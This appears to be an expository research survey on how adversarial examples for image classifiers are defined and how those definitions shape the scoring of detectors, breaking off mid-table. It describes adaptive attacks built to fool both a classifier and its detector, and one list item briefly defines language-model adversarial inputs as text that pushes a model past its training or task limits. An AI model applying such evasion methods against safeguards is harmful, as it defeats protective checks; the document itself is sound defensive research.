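# Definitions of adversarial examples and what they mean for detecting them

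## What adversarial examples and detectors are

An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make a machine-learning model err. The name comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a change too slight for a person to notice could alter how a neural network classified a picture. Researchers have since found similar attacks on speech recognition, malware filters and systems that process text. A detector is a procedure that accepts or rejects inputs to keep adversarial ones out. Many detectors did well in their designers' own tests but failed in later ones. Part of the problem is that "adversarial" has no settled meaning. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues note that the literature lacks a consistent definition, and they suggest that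 clearer rules might have reduced the field's cycle of proposing and breaking detectors.

### Classifiers, perturbations and budgets

Most of the formal work concerns image classifiers. A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. An image input is a list of numbers, usually from 0 to 1, with one number per pixel for a grey image and three (red, green and blue) for a colour one. A neural network uses these numbers to compute a probability for every label, then returns the most probable one.

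The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took the original, which the classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly, and raised or lowered each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. A person still sees the same panda, but GoogLeNet labelled the altered image "gibbon". The original photograph is called the clean input, the change made to it is the perturbation, and the largest change allowed, written ε, is the perturbation budget.

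Goodfellow and colleagues computed the perturbation directly from the loss used to train the network, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, ∇ₓL, gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the loss. They moved every value by ε in that direction in a single step: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL), where x is the clean image and x′ the perturbed one. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many smaller steps and brings the image back within the allowed distance of the original whenever a step exceeds it. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a specific one, such as "gibbon".

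Two distances are standard for measuring a perturbation against a budget, L2 and L∞. For example, if a clean image has three grey pixels with values (0.20, 0.50, 0.90) and the perturbed image has values (0.23, 0.46, 0.90), the pixels change by 0.03, −0.04 and 0. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, √(0.0009 + 0.0016 + 0) = 0.05. The L∞ distance is the largest absolute change to any pixel, which is 0.04.

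The choice of distance measure determines which changes an attacker can make. Under an L∞ budget of 0.04, the attacker can change all three pixels by 0.04 each, but the L2 distance is then about 0.07, which exceeds an L2 budget of 0.05. Under that L2 budget, the attacker can change a single pixel by 0.05, which exceeds the L∞ budget. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat such distances as reasonable approximations of human perception but grant that none measures it perfectly.

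Three collections of labelled images recur in the experiments. MNIST holds 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of object such as trucks and airplanes. ImageNet, in its usual form, has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. A common L∞ limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03, which means the attacker may change all 3,072 numbers in an image at once, each by up to eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

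### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

The obvious remedy is to make the classifier get perturbed inputs right. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial inputs with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set it out as one problem inside another:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

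For each training image x with label y, an attack searches the set S of allowed perturbations for the δ that makes the loss L largest. The training step then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce that worst loss, averaged (E) over the data. Mądry and colleagues used PGD for the search. When they restarted it from many random points, it kept reaching nearly the same loss, which they took as evidence that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

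Researchers measure success by robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Because nobody can try every perturbation, they mostly run strong attacks and count the images the model still classifies correctly. The figure they publish is therefore an upper bound that a better attack may lower.

Models have become more robust, but slowly. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error rate under their own one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Against stronger attacks, Mądry and colleagues reached 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2017. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard whose newest entries date from 2024. The best CIFAR-10 model there has a robust accuracy of 75.28% at a budget of 8/255, and the best ImageNet model has 62.12% at 4/255.

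Such models also do worse on clean images. The CIFAR-10 leader classifies 93.6% correctly, against 99.5% for the best classifier trained in the ordinary way, and on ImageNet the figures are 78.80% and 91.0%. Some of that gap comes from comparing different network designs. Bunzel compared each model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design and still found an average loss of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the budget.

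### From correcting to rejecting

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, report that researchers turned to detection because most attempts to classify adversarial inputs correctly had failed. A detector only has to flag an adversarial input, not classify it correctly, and something else can then take over. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, give the example of a face-recognition system that calls in a human when the detector raises an alarm. Engineers can also add a detector to an existing classifier without retraining it, and the system then loses accuracy on clean inputs only when the detector wrongly rejects them. Tramèr (2021) reports that researchers largely considered detection the easier task, but disputes this in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*.

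Many detectors use numbers computed inside the network. Each layer of a network turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones, and the list of numbers an inner layer computes for an input is a hidden representation of that input. Metzen and colleagues froze a trained CIFAR-10 classifier, attached a small second network to one of its inner layers, and trained this second network to tell the hidden representations of clean images from those of perturbed ones. Other detectors use only the classifier's final probabilities, or check whether two models agree.

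A detector can also be part of the classifier, which then has an extra output, "reject", alongside the ordinary labels. For such systems, the counterpart of robust accuracy is robust accuracy with detection, which is the share of inputs that the system classifies correctly when clean and either classifies correctly or rejects under every perturbation within the budget. Tramèr, who states the measure as an error rate, points out that without the condition on clean inputs, a system that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

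### How researchers score a detector

Most detectors give each input a suspicion score and reject the input if its score is above a chosen threshold. The threshold affects both the false-positive rate, which is the share of clean inputs that the detector rejects, and the false-negative rate, which is the share of adversarial inputs that it accepts. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more clean inputs.

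AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the chance that the detector scores a random adversarial input as more suspicious than a random clean one. Suppose three clean inputs score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two adversarial inputs score 0.5 and 0.9. The adversarial input scores higher in five of the six possible adversarial-clean pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value of 1 means every adversarial input scores higher than every clean one. A value near 0 means the detector almost always scores adversarial inputs as less suspicious than clean ones.

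A detector with a respectable AUROC can still perform poorly in use, because its user has to pick one threshold. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a second network, the verifier, to check a classifier's answers. The suspicion score is one minus the probability that the verifier assigns to the classifier's chosen label. Against PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.79, but the verifier caught 39% of the attacks when the threshold was set to reject 5% of clean images, and 22% when it was set to reject 1%.

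Against a different attack, with an L2 budget of 3.0, the AUROC was still 0.65, but at the 5% setting the verifier caught under 3% of the attacks, so it rejected clean images more often than adversarial ones. The comparison is not quite even, because the second attacker could change images more. An L∞ budget of 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by at most about 1.74 in L2 distance.

### Static and adaptive tests

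A detector's score also depends on what the attacker knew. A static test uses attacks made without knowledge of the detector, while an adaptive test uses attacks made to fool both the model and the detector.

Metzen and colleagues ran both static and adaptive tests. Their static test set was half clean and half adversarial, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the detector was right more than 80% of the time against every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%. In the adaptive test, the attack maximised (1 − σ) times the classifier's loss plus σ times the detector's loss, with σ between 0 and 1. At σ = 0.3 and σ = 0.4 the detector's accuracy dropped close to chance, while the classifier still got fewer than 30% of the images right. Training the detector on these attacks raised its accuracy above 70% again.

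Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. The attacker may be unaware of the detector, may know its type and how its designers trained it but not its parameters, or may know everything about it. With full knowledge, Carlini and Wagner got past all ten detectors they examined. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a 2021 survey by Aldahooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, uses much the same levels.

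Gilmer and colleagues attribute the large difference between the results of the two kinds of test to who moves first. An attacker who moves first follows a fixed procedure, which defines a distribution of inputs that the defender can sample and learn to recognise. If the defender moves first, the attacker can adapt the procedure to the finished detector, so there is no fixed distribution to learn.

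The verifier experiments fit this account. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked four older kinds of detector using the detectors' own suspicion scores, and each detector's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell to about 0.03 or lower. Their own verifier's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.01 when they left adaptive attacks out of its training.

### When attacks are rare

A detector with low error rates can still be of little use if few inputs are adversarial. Suppose 100 out of 1,000,000 inputs are adversarial, and a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly rejects 1% of clean inputs. It raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only 0.94% of its alarms are correct.

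On a test set like that of Metzen and colleagues, where half the inputs are adversarial, about 99% of the same detector's alarms would be right. Only the proportion of attacks differs. For even half of its alarms to be right in the first setting, the detector could reject at most about one clean input in 10,500. Handling ten thousand false alarms may take little effort if each triggers an automatic second check, but it takes a lot if each calls a human operator.

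### Why the definition matters

All of these scores require a definition that sorts the test inputs into positives, which the detector should reject, and negatives, which it should accept. Researchers have used different rules, for example, for perturbed images that the classifier still labels correctly. Metzen and colleagues counted these images as positives in their static test but left them out of their adaptive test. Vashagh and Razavi-Far kept only successful attacks on images that the classifier had labelled correctly beforehand. The same detector can get different scores under these rules.

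The definition also guides the choice of signal. A researcher who thinks of adversarial inputs as unnatural will measure how far an input lies from natural data, while one who thinks of them as close to clean inputs may check whether the label changes nearby. The definition also determines which attacks a detector must withstand. Gilmer and colleagues count any input that an attacker has designed to make the model err, including a video of a pay-per-view boxing match that a pirate has cropped to get it past a copyright filter. Cropping changes the picture far more than a small perturbation does, so someone who defines adversarial examples by small perturbations has no reason to test a detector on it.

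At least seven definitions are in play:

1. An adversarial example is an input that the model labels wrongly, where researchers disagree about which label counts as correct once an attacker has altered the input.
2. It is an input that lies within a fixed distance of a clean one and that the model gets wrong.
3. It is an input that natural data would not produce, because it lies off the data manifold, the small region of input space where researchers assume natural inputs to lie.
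4. It is an input that exploits a real but fragile pattern, one that predicts the label on clean data and stops doing so, or misleads, after a small perturbation.
5. It is an input that exploits a weakness of the function the network has learned, for instance the overlap that arises when a network stores more features than it has dimensions.
6. It is an input whose hidden representation falls into a cluster apart from those of clean inputs.
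7. For a language model, it is a text that gets the model to do what its training or its user's task rules out, often with no clean original to compare it with.

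## Three definitions that differ in which label counts as correct

An adversarial example makes a model err, and to call an output an error one has to compare it with some label taken as correct. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions they found in the literature by which label this is. Write h for the model, c for the true labelling, x for the clean input and x′ for an altered input close to it. An attack then succeeds

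- under prediction change, if h(x′) ≠ h(x), so that the model labels the altered input differently from the clean one;
- under corrupted instance, if h(x′) ≠ c(x), so that the model's label for the altered input differs from the true label of the clean one;
- under error region, if h(x′) ≠ c(x′), so that the model's label for the altered input differs from the true label of that same input.

Szegedy and colleagues used the first definition in 2013. Mądry and colleagues used the second, since their training loss compares the model's output on x + δ with the label of x. Diochnos and colleagues recommend the third because it is the only one under which a successful attack guarantees that the model misclassifies the input it receives.

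The three definitions are equivalent when two assumptions hold. The first, initial correctness, is that the model labels the clean input correctly, h(x) = c(x). This makes the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions equivalent. The second, truth proximity, is that a small change to the input does not change its true label, c(x′) = c(x). This makes the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions equivalent. Both assumptions hold for the altered panda photograph.

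### A worked example

Suppose an input is three bits, the true label is c = x₁ AND x₃, and the model has learned h = x₁ AND x₂. On the input (1,1,1) both give 1, so the model starts out correct. The attacker may flip one bit.

| Bit flipped | Altered input | Model's label | True label | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (0,1,1) | 0 | 0 | yes | yes | no |
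| x₂ | (1,0,1) | 0 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| x₃ | (1,1,0) | 1 | 0 | no | no | yes |

Flipping x₁ changes the true label, and the model correctly changes its answer, but this still counts as a successful attack under two of the definitions. Flipping x₃ also changes the true label, but the model's answer stays the same, which counts as a mistake only under the error-region definition.

Prediction change and corrupted instance give the same result in every row because the model's original answer was correct. They give different results if the clean input is (1,1,0), which the model labels 1 but whose true label is 0. This natural error counts under corrupted instance and error region even before anyone alters the input. If the attacker then flips x₂, the model's label and the true label are both 0. The model is now correct, but the flip counts as an attack under prediction change because the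 model's answer changed.

Diochnos and colleagues measured how far the definitions can diverge, using rules of this kind over 100 bits. They measured robustness as the average number of bits an attacker must flip. One of their learning algorithms starts with the AND of all 100 bits and drops a bit whenever it is 0 in a training input whose true label is 1. When the true rule involved 20 or more bits, such inputs were so rare that a sample of 7,232 almost never contained one, and the learned rule kept all 100 bits. A random input has about 50 zeros, and the attacker must flip all of them to change this model's output from 0 to 1. But if the true rule has 20 bits, the attacker can produce an error by setting just those bits to 1, which takes about 10 flips. The true label is then 1, while the model still outputs 0. This model is therefore about five times as robust under the first two definitions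 as under the third. The gap depends on the learning algorithm, since a second one, which learned rules of at most eight bits, scored nearly the same under all three definitions when the true rule had 20 bits or more.

Most experiments on images nevertheless use the corrupted-instance comparison. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, chose it after noting that a network can satisfy a prediction-change criterion by always giving the same wrong answer, and that the error region is usually impossible to measure because altered inputs come without labels. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) uses the same comparison with a limit on distance. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) defines robust accuracy by whether the prediction stays the same, but also requires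 the model to classify the clean image correctly, so its formula gives the same number as the corrupted-instance comparison.

### When the true class changes and the prediction does not

The x₃ row has a counterpart in images. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) show an MNIST digit 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels are changed, though some models still classify it as a 3. They call such inputs invariance adversarial examples. They use the term sensitivity adversarial examples for the familiar kind, where the model's prediction changes but the true class does not.

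To make altered digits automatically, the researchers took a test digit, searched for the closest training image of another class after small rotations and shifts, and changed the digit to look more like that image, within the budget. They also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a label other than the original. With an L∞ budget of 0.4, the automatic method succeeded on 37% of its images and the hand edits on 88%.

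One model came with a proof that it gives the original label for at least 87% of MNIST test images under every perturbation of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it matched the original label 96% of the time, but it matched the labels people gave the altered images only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it matched people's labels 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would. The proof is correct, but it concerns whether h(x′) = c(x), while the experiment tested whether h(x′) = c(x′).

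Training a network to resist sensitivity attacks also made it more vulnerable to invariance attacks. On digits altered within a budget of 0.3 that people now assigned to a different class, an ordinary network gave the new label 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at that budget never did. Rotating and shifting the training images helped somewhat, but models trained this way against large perturbations still did worse than the ordinary network. Three years later, *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reported that no method yet improved resistance to invariance attacks while preserving resistance to sensitivity attacks.

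A measure of distance could avoid the problem if it always placed inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task itself, because anyone who had one could label every new input correctly by finding its nearest labelled example.

MNIST is a favourable case for this attack, because a budget of 0.4 lets every pixel move almost halfway from black to white. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is less than a tenth of that, but it does not guarantee truth proximity either. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier with a robust accuracy of 73.71% and collected the 2,629 attacked test images that it got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled these images.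 An image counted as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. Some showed no clear object, but in 39% of the 727, a majority of the people chose the same new class as the classifier.

This is the x₁ row of the example, where the true label changes and the model's prediction changes with it. The benchmark scores these images as successful attacks, although the model classifies them correctly under the error-region definition. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rose to 79.49%. The exact figure is uncertain because it relies on three labellers from the research team, and some of the pictures were hard to label even before the attack. Still, each person's accuracy was at least 21% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions. *A Note on Implementation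 Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) gives less formal evidence of the same effect at 8/255. People at a lecture, given a short list of classes, agreed with the label the attacker had aimed for.

### Intent, success and closeness

The three formulas all define an adversarial example by what the model did with an altered input. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow prefers to define it by the attacker's intent, as an input that someone has deliberately made in order to get a wrong answer from the model. Goodfellow coined the term while helping to write the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues.

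Under this definition, an adversarial example doesn't have to be a slightly changed clean image, or involve a clean image at all. Goodfellow's example is a photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, taken to find a setting strange enough to confuse a vision model. The model tagged it only as "material". The attack also doesn't have to work. If adversarial examples were misclassified by definition, the error rate on them would always be 100%, and nobody could use it to compare models.

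Goodfellow also judges mistakes against an absolute standard of correct behaviour rather than human perception, because people fall for optical illusions too. This is close to the error-region definition but doesn't require the attack to succeed. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, including Goodfellow, 2018) gives a practical reason for this standard: if "adversarial" meant departing from human judgement, nobody could make an adversarial example for a human. Elsayed and colleagues tried to make such examples, showing 38 people pictures for about a fifteenth of a second and asking them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. In one condition the picture belonged to neither class, for example an airplane perturbed so that image classifiers would call it a dog. The perturbations influenced what people chose.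 Although Elsayed and colleagues held an error-region view of what a mistake is, they used a corrupted-instance test to decide which images a classifier had got wrong, comparing its output with the human label of the clean original.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of what attackers know, require that someone crafted the input and that it succeeded, but they do not require a clean original. In the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech (2025) mention neither intent nor an attacker. They define x′ as an adversarial example to x if the two are close, both belong to the same meaningful class, and the model labels x correctly and x′ wrongly. This definition includes initial correctness and truth proximity, so the three formulas always give the same result. But it excludes two of the three flips in the worked example, including the one that made the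 model wrong without changing its answer.

Some definitions also require that nobody notice the change. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) found that people picked out more than 80% of the images perturbed at 8/255, and concluded that such attacks may be too noticeable to count as truly successful. Applied strictly, this requirement would exclude many of the attacks in the standard CIFAR-10 benchmark, as well as the apple photograph, where there is no change to notice.

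In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) point out another difficulty with definitions by closeness. Distance is symmetric, so if a model labels one of two neighbouring images correctly and the other wrongly, closeness alone does not determine which is adversarial. Mu and Lim follow the usual convention that the clean input is the correctly labelled one. If the model mislabels an untouched photograph but correctly labels its neighbour, the photograph therefore meets the mathematical conditions for an adversarial example. They do not regard this as a flaw and keep the definition.

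This matters more for a detector, which normally receives one image without the nearby image it would be compared with or a record of how it was made. Definitions based on intent don't help the detector either. If someone photographed an apple in a mesh bag without meaning to fool anything, the photo would be a clean input under such a definition, even though its pixels could be identical to those of Goodfellow's picture.

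### Which inputs a detector should reject

These disagreements matter when a researcher builds a test set, because some perturbed images will not have fooled the model. Such failed attacks count as adversarial examples under Goodfellow's definition but not under Fenaux and Kerschbaum's.

Published tests differ in the same way. *Measuring the Contribution of Multiple Model Representations in Detecting Adversarial Instances* (2021) counted all 9,125 perturbed images as positives, whether or not they fooled the model. The paper notes that this probably mattered little for two of its attacks, which seldom failed, but leaves open how much it mattered for the one-step gradient attack, which failed more often. *AdvCheck* (2023) divides the number of detected examples by the number of misclassified ones, which excludes failed attacks. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) separates successful attacks, failed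 attacks and legitimate inputs. Its main detection rate covers only successful attacks, but it does not count an alarm on a failed attack as a false positive, because the alarm can reveal an attacker early.

The choice can move the reported figures a long way. Imagine a test with 1,000 perturbed and 1,000 clean images, in which every perturbation leaves the true class unchanged:

| Group | Images | Rejected by the detector |
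|---|---|---|
| Perturbed, model wrong | 400 | 360 |
| Perturbed, model right | 600 | 120 |
| Clean, model right | 950 | 20 |
| Clean, model wrong | 50 | 30 |

The same decisions by the same detector then give these results:

| What counts as a positive | Share of positives rejected | Share of negatives rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, with failed ones left out | 360 of 400, or 90% | 50 of 1,000, or 5% |
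| All perturbed images | 480 of 1,000, or 48% | 50 of 1,000, or 5% |
| All images the model gets wrong | 390 of 450, or 87% | 140 of 1,550, or 9% |

The last row uses an error formula alone, regardless of whether anyone altered the image. Natural errors therefore count as positives and failed attacks as negatives, and failed attacks account for 120 of the 140 false alarms. The appropriate row depends on the detector's purpose. An operator who wants to find attackers benefits from an alarm on a failed attack, but not from one on an unaltered photograph that the model misclassified. An operator who only wants to avoid wrong answers benefits when the detector rejects a natural error, but loses a correct answer when it rejects a failed attack.

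Some researchers avoid the choice by scoring the classifier and the detector together. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) argues that an attack on a system with a detector succeeds only if it both changes the prediction and escapes detection. It also argues that the usual curve of detections against false alarms gives a system no credit for attacks that its classifier withstands. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) measures success in this sense with the undetected rate, the share of all attacks that both fool the classifier and escape detection. In the example it is 40 in 1,000, or 4%.

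*Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) writes the same quantity, the undetected rate, as the false-negative rate on successful attacks times the attack's success rate, here 10% × 40% = 4%. A more robust classifier that only 10% of attacks can fool, paired with a poor detector that misses 40% of those, also scores 4%. Because the undetected rate doesn't separate the classifier's contribution from the detector's, it is a fair measure of a whole system but a poor one for comparing detectors attached to different classifiers. It also ignores clean inputs, so its users report a false-positive rate beside it. Robust accuracy with detection combines both in one figure.

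### The cost of knowing the true label

The example stipulated that no perturbation changed the true class. Without that stipulation, the first column of the table is in doubt. In the CIFAR-10 study by Bartoldson and colleagues, about 11% of the attacks that the benchmark counted as successes were images on which the model agreed with most of the people. If a detector accepted one of these images, that would count as a false negative, although the classifier's label matched what people saw. The altered MNIST digits lead to the opposite mistake. Nearly all of them count as failed attacks on the certified model when scored against their original labels, so a test that leaves out failed attacks would discard the inputs on which the model is most often wrong.

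*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (2020) includes a human study of the attacks that its detector missed. The study was meant to show that many of these attacks were "deflected", meaning that the attacker got past the detector only by making the image actually resemble the target class. Classifying such an image as the target class is no longer an error, at least under the error-region definition.

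Goodfellow describes human labelling of attack images as slow and costly, and an adaptive test requires more of it because it produces new images for every detector. Human labels also may not settle which class is correct. Tramèr and colleagues needed a "garbage" class for inputs that cannot be labelled, and Elsayed and colleagues point out that it is hard to say what the real class is when an image is not a picture of a real object.

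Diochnos and colleagues respond that a researcher can define success by the error region and estimate it by other means. The usual estimate, as Goodfellow describes it, gives every point within a set distance of a clean image the same label as that image. The distance should be as large as possible, so that the test covers more of the input space, but small enough that the class never changes.

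## Inputs within a fixed distance of a clean one

Most published robustness figures use the second definition, under which an input x̂ is adversarial for a model f if some clean input x with label y lies within distance ε of it and f(x̂) ≠ y. This definition adds a distance limit to the corrupted-instance comparison, and it has the same weakness when ε is large enough for the true class to change.

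This definition is precise enough to support proofs. Tramèr used it to show that a detector that withstands perturbations of size ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands perturbations of size ε/2, although the classifier is far too slow to run. Many published detectors had scores so high that the classifiers built from them would have been a breakthrough, but their designers never claimed one.

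### Robust risk with and without detection

Risk is the share of inputs a system gets wrong, or one minus its accuracy. For a classifier f that must always return a label, the robust risk at distance ε is

R_adv^ε(f) = E[ max over x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε of 1{f(x̂) ≠ y} ]

The indicator 1{·} equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise, and E averages over clean inputs x with their labels y. Because of the maximum, x counts as an error if even one perturbation succeeds.

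For a classifier g with the extra output ⊥, meaning "reject", the robust risk with detection is

R_adv-det^ε(g) = E[ max over x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε of 1{g(x) ≠ y or g(x̂) ∉ {y, ⊥}} ]

Here x counts as an error if g mislabels or rejects the clean version, or if g gives any perturbed version a wrong label. Robust accuracy is one minus the first risk, and robust accuracy with detection is one minus the second.

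### Building a classifier from a detector

Suppose g has a robust risk with detection of β at distance ε. Tramèr builds a classifier f from it, which treats an input x̂ as follows:

1. Run g on x̂. If g returns a label, return that label.
2. If g rejects x̂, search the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that g accepts. Call it x′ and return g(x′).
3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

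The robust risk of f at distance ε/2 is then at most β. To see why, take a clean input x with label y on which g is robust, meaning that g labels x correctly and returns only y or a rejection within ε of x. Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε/2, to x̂.

If g accepts x̂, the label must be y, because x̂ lies within ε of x. If g rejects x̂, the search begins, and it cannot come up empty, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and g accepts x. The search may find some other accepted input x′ first. But by the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route,

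d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

So x′ also lies within ε of x. The only label g returns within that distance is y, so f returns y. This makes f robust at ε/2 on every input where g is robust with detection at ε. On clean inputs f does at least as well as g, because it returns g's label whenever g gives one. Where g rejects the input, which already counts as an error, f gives an answer that may be right.

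An example shows why the distance halves. Suppose the inputs are points on a line, and the two clean inputs are 0, labelled A, and 10, labelled B. The detector returns A from −1 to 1, returns B from 9 to 11, and rejects everything else. It is robust on both clean inputs at ε = 8, since it labels no point within 8 of 0 as B and no point within 8 of 10 as A. The classifier built from it searches within a distance of 4. If an attacker moves 0 to 4, the search covers the points from 0 to 8, finds only points labelled A, and gives the right answer. If the attacker moves 0 to 6, the search covers 2 to 10 and finds only points labelled B, so the classifier wrongly returns B, whereas the detector would have rejected the input.

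No classifier without a reject option could be robust on both clean inputs at a distance of 5, because the point 5 is equally far from both and can have only one label. The reject option therefore helps in this setting, but only by a factor of two in distance.

Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits one bit as either 000 or 111. The receiver can detect one or two flipped bits, because the result is never a valid codeword. Choosing the nearest codeword corrects one flip (001 becomes 000) but not two (if 000 was sent, 011 becomes 111). In the construction, a clean image is the codeword, the attacker's perturbation is the noise, and the classifier f decodes a rejected image by looking for an accepted one nearby.

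Searching for an accepted image takes far more computation than decoding three bits. At an L∞ distance of 4/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine values, which makes about 10^2,931 images to check. A neural network's decisions have no simple structure that would let an algorithm skip most of them. The construction needs no extra training data, because it uses the trained detector unchanged and adds computation only when an input arrives.

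Any limit on robust classifiers that holds regardless of their running time therefore also holds for detectors, at twice the distance. Tramèr's example is a proof by Tsipras and colleagues (2019) that, on certain tasks, every classifier with high clean accuracy has a robust risk of at least some β at distance ε. Detectors with the same clean accuracy then have a robust risk with detection of at least β at 2ε. (Tramèr writes ε/2 here, but the theorem gives 2ε.) A result that robust learning needs more training data than ordinary learning carries over to detectors in the same way, but results that depend on the classifier being fast do not.

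### Building a detector from a classifier

Conversely, a classifier f whose robust risk at ε/2 is β can be turned into a detector. The detector runs f on the input and searches within ε/2 of it for a point that f labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects the input. Otherwise, it returns f's label. Tramèr proves that the detector's robust risk with detection at ε is at most β.

If f is robust at ε/2 on a clean input x, it gives the correct label y to every point within ε/2 of x, so the detector accepts x with label y. Suppose an attacker could move x by at most ε to some x̂ that the detector accepts with a wrong label ŷ. Then f would give ŷ to every point within ε/2 of x̂. The midpoint between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, so f would have to give it both y and ŷ, which is impossible.

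Tramèr states this result for any metric, but the proof needs the midpoint to exist, as it does for L2 and L∞. The proof fails if distance is the number of changed pixels, because half of a one-pixel limit is half a pixel, which allows no change.

The detector gains robustness but loses clean accuracy, because it also rejects clean inputs that lie too near a boundary between labels. Its clean accuracy is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 leader on RobustBench, for example, classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and has a robust accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255. A detector built on that model would withstand perturbations of up to 16/255 on 75.28% of images, but it would also answer correctly on only 75.28% of clean images. The classifier alone gets about another 18% of clean images right, and the detector would reject these.

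### The survey of fourteen detectors

Tramèr illustrates the theorem with two invented claims about CIFAR-10. One team announces a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, and another announces a detector with 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255. By the theorem, the two claims are equivalent apart from running time. When the paper appeared, the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255, so specialists would have been suspicious of the first claim. They might have accepted the second as a good result on an easier problem.

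To check real detectors this way, Tramèr needed their robust risk with detection, which most designers had not reported. The figures they did report give an upper bound on it:

R_adv-det^ε(g) ≤ FPR + FNR + R(g)

FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates at one threshold, and R(g) is the error rate on clean inputs. The system can fail on an image in three ways: the classifier mislabels the clean version, the detector wrongly rejects the clean version, or the detector misses an attack on it. Adding the three rates counts an image twice if the system fails on it in two of these ways, so the designers' claim may be stronger than the bound suggests.

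Raghuram and colleagues (2021), for instance, reported a clean error of 5% on CIFAR-10, with at most 19% false negatives and 20% false positives under attacks limited to an L2 distance of 4.0. These rates add up to at most 44%, so robust accuracy with detection is at least 56%. The theorem then implies that a classifier with 56% robust accuracy exists at an L2 distance of 2.0, where the best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

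An earlier detector by Miller and colleagues (2019) had a claimed robust accuracy with detection of 75% at an L2 distance of 2.9. The claim implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that distance, 1.45, where the best classifier reached 30%. A distance of 1.45 lets the attacker change all 3,072 numbers in the image by about 0.026 each, or change two of them from 0 to 1.

The 14 detectors yield 16 claims, because two of them had results on two datasets. Ten of the claims are:

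| Data and distance | Detector's budget ε | Claimed accuracy with detection at ε | Best classifier's accuracy at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L2 | 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| MNIST, L2 | 8.9 | at least 74% | 0% |
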